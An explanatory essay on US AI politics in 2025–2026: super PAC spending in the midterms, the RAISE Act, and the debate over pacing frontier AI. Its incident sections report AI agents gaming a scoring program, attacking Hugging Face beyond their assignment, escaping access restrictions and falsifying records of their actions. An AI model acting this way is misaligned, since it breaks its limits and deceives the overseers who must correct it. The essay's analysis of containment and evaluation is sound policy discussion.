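The label "accelerationist" comes mostly from outsiders such as The Standard, and NPR's reporters prefer "tech right". It fairly describes how the administration treated legal restraints in 2025, when it removed federal ones and attacked state ones to speed up AI. It fits the treatment of the testing institute less well, because officials kept the institute working and gave it new tasks.

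From April 2026 the label becomes misleading. Verdon fears a government that decides who may use the most capable AI, and the Trump administration did this for part of June 2026. Throughout both years, the administration refused to impose binding safety laws on developers, which accelerationists would applaud. But it kept the power to restrain a particular company when it chose, and accelerationists have as much reason to object to that as safety advocates do.

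## Leading the Future in the 2026 elections

In 2025, between Trump's two attempts to override state AI laws, some of AI's richest backers began raising money to elect a Congress that would override them. Their group, Leading the Future, became one of the biggest single-issue spenders in the 2026 elections. Most of its candidates won, but that is much weaker evidence of its spending's influence than it appears.

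### The donors and the two party arms

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk spent $474 million to keep Congress Republican* explains. It can't give candidates money, but it can buy advertisements for or against them.

The network launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman of OpenAI also gave $25 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, puts Andreessen and Horowitz's total political donations at $116 million and those of Brockman and his wife, Anna, at $50 million, most of it for Republicans.

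Leading the Future supports both parties, through a Republican arm called American Mission and a Democratic arm called Think Big. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces this model to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties. Such a group can influence even legislators it spends nothing on, if they fear becoming its next target.

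Voters may not know what the group behind an advertisement wants. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an American Mission advertisement that called congressional candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. Gober won his primary, but his victory doesn't show that Texans wanted lighter AI regulation.

### How accelerationist the aim is

Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Supporting national rules isn't accelerationist in itself, since Anthropic also prefers a federal standard and a national law could be stricter than California's. Whether overriding state laws speeds up AI depends on what replaces them.

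Other evidence links the group to accelerationism. When it launched, it said it would oppose candidates it thought would slow AI development, according to The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025). Andreessen, one of its largest donors, calls himself an accelerationist. Chow calls such groups "pro-acceleration" in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

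The group describes its aims in milder terms. Its strategist Zac Moffatt spoke in September 2026 of "responsible policies that protect workers, families, and communities". An article on Rep. Lieu's official website reports that both Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, accept some guardrails and agree on issues such as protecting children online. So Leading the Future shares the accelerationists' desire for speed but not Verdon's view that no regulation is best for now. Its choice of opponents is a better guide than its statements to how much regulation it would accept.

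### The contest over Alex Bores

Its main target was Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Developers of the most capable models must publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A new state office will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed also banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done, but Hochul negotiated the ban's removal.

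What remains of the act resembles California's SB 53, with a shorter deadline for reporting most incidents. Leading the Future still presented it as part of a patchwork of state laws that would slow American progress and help China. The objection is coherent for a group that wants national rules, but few of the act's duties would slow a developer much.

Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary in June 2026 would effectively decide the winner. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Public First, funded by Anthropic and other supporters of regulation, spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using federal records, gives a combined total of $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of those figures. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by a few thousand votes.

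Bores's defeat removed a prominent opponent, but his replacement was no friendlier. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash nearly elected him. The attacks did make Bores famous, but Calvin's explanation leaves out the $15 million that Public First spent on his behalf, and the two effects can't be separated using one election.

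The attacks had a clearer effect on the group's own donors. According to a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV Profit, employees' anger over the Bores race led Brockman to back out of a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder the group had named, said in October that he wouldn't donate again.

### Forty-one of forty-eight

Bloomberg counted 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates (85 percent) as elected, with two races still uncalled, and 10 of Public First's 17 (59 percent). But many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in seats their party was almost certain to win.

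A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 percent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance should expect about 43 victories, even if its advertisements change no votes. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy and thinks groups use it both to buy loyalty and to improve their records.

Spending on a safe seat can still affect who holds it, because where one party always wins in November, its primary chooses the representative. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries because it thought money did more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. Some of its November winners may therefore owe it their nominations. Finding out how many would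 require comparing them with similar candidates it didn't support.

Contested general elections went badly for it. These are some of the closely watched races in which either network had spent money:

| Race | AI network's spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a linked group, over $4 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Democrat |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future, about $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Democrat |
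| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary | Democrat |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future, over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) in the primaries | Democrat |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Democrat |
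| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Republican |

Democrats won all of these except Nebraska, where the Republican's main challenger was an independent. A candidate's party predicts the result much better than which network helped the candidate. White counted more broadly and found that crypto and AI groups were on the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called, but most of the money they spent in those races came from the crypto industry, including more than $64 million in Ohio.

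### The sums spent on Darline Graham

Graham took over her late brother Lindsey's Senate seat in July 2026. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

Published figures for the AI money behind Graham range from $2 million to $4.8 million, partly because people add up different super PACs' required filings with the Federal Election Commission. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* gives just over $2 million for American Mission alone. Stan and UA.News reach $4.8 million by adding a second committee, which UA.News identifies as Building the Future. That would make the newer group's share up to $2.8 million. Miller and colleagues attribute the whole $4.8 million to Building the Future, which is hard to reconcile with American Mission's spending.

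Bloomberg and White both give about $4.1 million. Totals depend partly on when they were counted, and Tech Influence Watch, White's database of political spending, at one point listed only $1,194,965 from American Mission. Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* cites $4.5 million from third-quarter filings. That is more than White's later, post-election total, so the two counts probably cover different groups. The safest summary is that Leading the Future's Republican arm spent a little over $2 million, and that it and its ally together spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million.

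The defeat doesn't show that this money was useless or harmful, since Graham might have lost by more without it. Much of it arrived in the final weeks, when she already looked likely to lose. Groups often spend most on candidates in trouble, so heavy spending can accompany defeat even where it helps.

### What moved the voters

The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections and lost most of his biggest races too. The country voted about four points more Democratic than public information had suggested, according to *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026). A Republican who seemed to have a reasonable chance of winning in September could therefore lose in November for reasons unrelated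 to AI.

Anger at data centres probably contributed. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Exit polling found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions, and two-thirds told NBC's pollsters that AI would harm society more than help it. Yet Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found AI "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

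Both findings can be right, because someone may regard prices, immigration and data centres as major factors but name prices when asked what mattered most. The first question measures how widespread a concern is, not whether it outweighs the others. Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

Opposition to data centres didn't always change votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans opposed having a new one in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* draws on an August survey of 1,000 adults. Among those who opposed a local data centre, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. Opponents were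 still more likely to favour Democrats when the analysis controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But some people may have turned against data centres because Trump supported them, in which case their politics shaped their view of data centres.

This anger also does not amount to support for safety bodies. When the researchers asked for reasons, 28 percent of respondents mentioned environmental damage, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills, which an AI testing institute would not lower. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

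### The networks' own accounts

Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, to the House. It transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, who won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi, an opponent of SB 1047, was giving up. But the Republicans it backed fared poorly. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead the group, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", which overstates AI's role as an issue in a national Democratic victory.

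Leading the Future also claimed successes and plans to spend again in 2028. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". That is true of ordinary legislation, and Democrats, who fell short of 60 seats, would need some Republican votes. But Leading the Future also needs 60 votes to override state laws, its main target, because blocking a federal law leaves them in force.

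The 41 winning candidates backed by Leading the Future may not all vote as it wants. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails to ensure that AI develops "carefully and transparently". In Florida the group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Its money may still buy it a hearing when legislators negotiate details, but election results can't measure that influence.

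### Anthropic's money on the other side

Both sides of the dispute over AI regulation were well funded. Public First, which supports regulation, says it spent more than $63 million, while Leading the Future, which opposes it, spent at least $54 million. According to WYSU (2026), Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a related nonprofit, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines". Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

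Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit Public First Action from spending Anthropic's money on elections. This limits the company's direct role, but a gift that pays for other campaigning can free a network's remaining funds for elections. Public First Action doesn't publish its donor list, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it depends on Anthropic.

Anthropic's gifts make Andreessen's charge of regulatory capture more plausible than when he aimed it at people paid to study AI risk, because a leading developer is now helping to finance a campaign for rules on its own industry. The RAISE Act, like SB 53, is poor evidence of capture, because its main duties fall on Anthropic and other large developers. A better test will be whether Public First's allies ask Congress for rules that would keep new competitors out.

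## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI lost control of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face. At the time, Leading the Future was campaigning for light regulation, and OpenAI's president was one of its largest donors. In September Dario Amodei called on the industry to adopt pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told companies to move as fast as they could. Even people sympathetic to acceleration disagreed about which advice would bring more progress.

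### The July attack and the pauses

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both of which study AI risk.

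A mistake in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. The agents looked for ways to fool the scoring program, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined in anyway. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

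These agents were cheating on a test. Nothing in the findings suggests that they were seeking power or trying to hurt anyone, so the attack is of little help in estimating how likely extinction is. But it is strong evidence that OpenAI couldn't contain its systems. Cotra, writing in her own name, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get.

Other developers had similar accidents. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The same article says that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging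 Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The spread of incidents across companies makes it hard to blame one careless developer, though a count of incidents doesn't show how often agents misbehave.

In August, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In September, another agent got past restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses were short, and by early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz called the latest frontier model.

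### What the outside investigators added

The outside investigation changed the public account of the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had believed only one or two agents were involved. OpenAI first reported that its agents broke in to steal the answers to the test, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mostly trying to understand the scoring.

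OpenAI deserves some of the credit. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company had disclosed the agents' secret message board at a security conference three weeks earlier. OpenAI also gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and when they complained of gaps in the data, it invited them back and supplied more. The evidence suggests that outsiders can correct and complete a company's account, but not that they would have discovered the attack by themselves.

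OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. They spent six days on its premises and could not look into earlier incidents during training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

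Wijk and colleagues admit they felt the pressure METR's Rif Saurous described to California's senators. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and say this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and their frankness is a reason to trust them. But the pressure is an argument for giving evaluators a legal right of entry.

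### Amodei's two essays

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he opposed slowing down in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He thought a pause then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 there were systems that could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, and he thought researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year or two.

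The July attack was one of his two reasons for changing his mind. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, though the attack itself can't confirm that forecast. His other reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR thought much of the speedup came from AI's help.

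Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each company, as some bank supervisors do. They would have desks, access badges and company laptops, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company followed its own safety practices. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of development, and governments to seek an agreement with China.

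On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* turned to legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his proposals:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
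- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- Companies would have to meet safety standards that rise with their models' capabilities before going further.

The rules on training and internal use would cover unreleased systems like the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and courts to hold companies liable for carelessness even if they followed every rule. This separates him from the accelerationists who want one light national standard.

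### How much a waiting period would slow development

The waiting period would give people time to study a new model before it helped build another. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear chain reaction from speeding out of control. Freedom Bunker objects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would be a large share of any laboratory's lead, since Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

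The actual loss would usually be smaller than the wait, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. If nothing else changed, it would be:

Delay = waiting period × (1 − old research speed / new research speed)

Suppose a new model would make research 20 percent faster. A 90-day wait would then delay the next model by 15 days. The delay grows with the model's contribution to research:

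| The new model would make research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent faster | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

This feature of the proposal is sensible because a wait slows progress only a little while AI contributes little to its own development. It slows progress most when each model greatly speeds up the next, which is the situation Amodei fears.

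The delays would add up, though. If a company produced two models a year and each doubled the speed of research, 90-day waits would set it back 90 days a year. Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to 12 months at most, so a law that bound only American companies could use up that lead in two to four years. It might happen sooner, since Freedom Bunker reports that a Chinese model published in November scored only 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, although a single index can't measure the whole gap.

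Amodei would respond by limiting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment and making American models harder to steal. These measures might protect the lead, but they make his proposed agreement with China harder to reach. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's first essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve America's monopoly, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

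### What companies and governments have done

Anthropic has introduced a 14-day waiting period of its own. It exempts safety research, and Amodei says the wait may grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. By the arithmetic above, a wait this short would do little to slow development and is closer to a trial run.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. It has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the number means little without knowing how many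 were serious.

One critic on social media accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as moral restraint. Anthropic had already disclosed the postponement in its IPO prospectus in October and had given better protection against theft as the reason, so Amodei probably didn't invent the explanation for his essay. Outsiders still can't easily tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November.

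Embedded evaluation has begun, but in a weaker form than Amodei described. METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. When METR published its findings on the speed of Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to Freedom Bunker. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI has since allowed evaluators in. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes these steps but says neither company gives outsiders the full access of an employee, because both have trade secrets to protect. He also fears that a company could, if it wanted to, satisfy a rule on risk reports without revealing much.

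Competitors that agree to develop products more slowly may break antitrust law. Amodei has asked whether the government could grant exemptions, and by November lawyers were advising laboratories on how to limit the legal risk, for example in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). Antitrust scrutiny is justified because companies that agree to slow down for safety could also use the agreement to protect their profits, so a public authority would need to set or supervise the terms.

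Companies would also need a way to measure the pace they were limiting. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity usually means a better base model, but later training can make it a much better agent without lowering its perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore miss some of the abilities that made the July attack possible.

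No federal law requires any of this. The White House accord is voluntary, and cooperation between governments has so far produced little more than a hotline for America and China to report incidents.

### Huang's case for speed

Huang gave his advice, "Run as fast as you can", on 15 September at a San Francisco conference where Amodei also spoke. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), quoting The Guardian, reports that Huang said companies should wait to release a product until they know it is safe, instead of asking the government to intervene. The day before the conference, President Trump phoned Huang while Huang was on stage and called the growing concern about AI a "hoax". In December, Huang told Congress that winning the global competition was imperative for national security and prosperity, the L.A. Times reports.

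Huang's advice to withhold unsafe products is sound, and Anthropic followed it when it restricted Mythos. But the advice would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened before any release. Elon Musk takes a similar position. He wrote "Dario is right" but expected research to continue at the same speed while companies withheld some new abilities from the public. This would leave the most capable models inside laboratories that have already failed to contain them.

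Huang also sells the chips that companies use to train their models, so a slowdown could reduce his sales. Amodei has financial interests too. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its share sale 11 days before his second essay, and its shares rose almost 16 percent on the day he published it. The investor Michael Burry, who doubts that today's models will lead to human-level AI, says warnings of danger work as advertising before share sales. Perhaps they do, but the outside investigation of the July attack is evidence that doesn't depend on Amodei's motives.

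David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, replied that if Amodei truly believes AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Amodei answers that careful developers can make the risk very small, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Sacks still has a point, because a promise to stop means little unless Anthropic says what evidence would trigger it. Mowshowitz, who wants far more caution than Sacks does, makes almost the same complaint.

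### Whether safety advocates want control

Several opponents argue that pacing is really about power. The newsletter Dossier makes the fullest version of this argument, claiming that the fight is over "who gets to control America’s AI future". It accepts that most people who fear AI are sincere, but says they see themselves as the only responsible stewards of the technology, so their proposals always put a few approved companies and evaluators in charge. It also repeats Andreessen's warning that safety rules would expand as content moderation did on social media.

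Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that the supposedly independent evaluators belong to the same network of donors, friends and former colleagues as Anthropic's leaders. The complaint is not just partisan, since Hendrycks, who fears AI far more than Hot Air does, has described similar ties. Even honest evaluators can share a company's blind spots. Governments could reduce the problem by choosing the evaluators themselves and including some from outside that network.

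The charge of seeking control fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. An evaluator can report a problem but can't stop a model, while an agency that can forbid a company to train one has real power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, calls that agency the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI with human values but none on aligning the officials. Amodei does ask for a defined procedure before the government blocks a model. It would also help to let courts overturn decisions and to require the government to publish its reasons. Without any law, companies would still face the kind of informal intervention that took Mythos offline in June.

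Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* cites the American meat inspection law of 1906 as an example of regulatory capture. The big Chicago packers supported federal inspection because it helped them to export, and they persuaded Congress to make taxpayers pay for it. Their smaller competitors then had to meet the same requirements. Whether an AI law would affect smaller companies in the same way depends on who must comply. Anthropic's own framework for such a law, published in June, would cover only developers that train very large models and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Most start-ups would be exempt, but a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up with Anthropic would not.

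The critics also disagree about what Anthropic would gain. Some say Amodei wants to slow his competitors so Anthropic can stay ahead, while others say Anthropic has fallen behind and wants everyone else to wait. A waiting period would mainly hold back whoever had the best new model, so it would be an odd way to protect a lead.

### Accelerationists who would accept some rules

A person can favour pacing because it might bring more progress in the long run. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums this up in the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The slogan adapts a military saying, meaning that people who hurry lose more time to mistakes than they save.

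Whether that is true of AI depends on how likely a serious accident is and how people would react to one. Suppose caution delays development by six weeks a year, and an accident would lead governments to ban frontier training for two years, or 104 weeks. If caution prevents the accident, it saves time on average when the yearly chance of an accident without it is above about 6 percent. OpenAI's pauses in August and September show that even an accident that hurts nobody can delay a developer.

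Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research group, makes a political argument for compromise. In his essay "Failing the future", written before the July attack, he warned that hands-off politics would not last. He expected public hostility to make regulation inevitable and thought delay would only make the rules worse. He advised accelerationists to accept some guardrails and support policies that politicians could defend, before people who wanted to pause all progress took over.

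James Pethokoukis, who writes for supporters of faster growth, replied to Leicht in *Regulate AI now—or else?* (Faster, Please!). He conceded that the polls looked bad and that opposition to data centres was spreading, but thought there was also a real case for "keeping calm". Hostile polls don't show that a particular rule is good, and a rule written in a hurry may be hard to repeal.

Events since then have mostly supported Leicht's forecast about public pressure. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polls in which 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. About four in five want safety rules even if they slow development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Casar dismissed Amodei's second essay, saying "Laws are better" than blog posts.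 In California, opponents defeated SB 1047 in 2024, and two years later the governor's experts recommended stricter measures.

But the California experts might have recommended the same measures after the July attack even if SB 1047 had passed. Opponents of regulation have also gained two years without those rules, and Trump can still veto a federal law despite his party's losses in November. Whether accelerationists should follow Leicht's advice therefore depends on how long they expect this political protection to last. The advice makes sense if they think another serious accident is likely, but not if they expect public anger to fade.

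### Better containment instead of slower research

An accelerationist can accept everything the investigators found and still oppose pacing. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and put them in an insecure test environment. Engineers can correct both mistakes without making the next model less capable, and companies that fail to correct them can be sued for the damage. Better models can also help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and an American slowdown would leave Chinese developers free to continue. On this view, governments should punish careless testing and let research continue.

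This answer is right that delay alone doesn't make anyone safer. A company that waited six weeks and changed nothing would face the same danger afterward. Many of the measures Amodei describes, including outside evaluators and better security, would be useful even without a slowdown.

Repairs have to keep up with the models. OpenAI promised stricter controls after the July escape, but another agent got past its restrictions in September. An accelerationist could fairly reply that this escape was much smaller and that OpenAI stopped the training run. If escapes keep getting smaller as models improve, containment is working and the case for pacing is weaker, but if they grow with the models' abilities, companies will need more time between models. Two incidents are too few to establish either trend. To look for one, evaluators would need companies to show them minor escapes as well as those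 that made the news.
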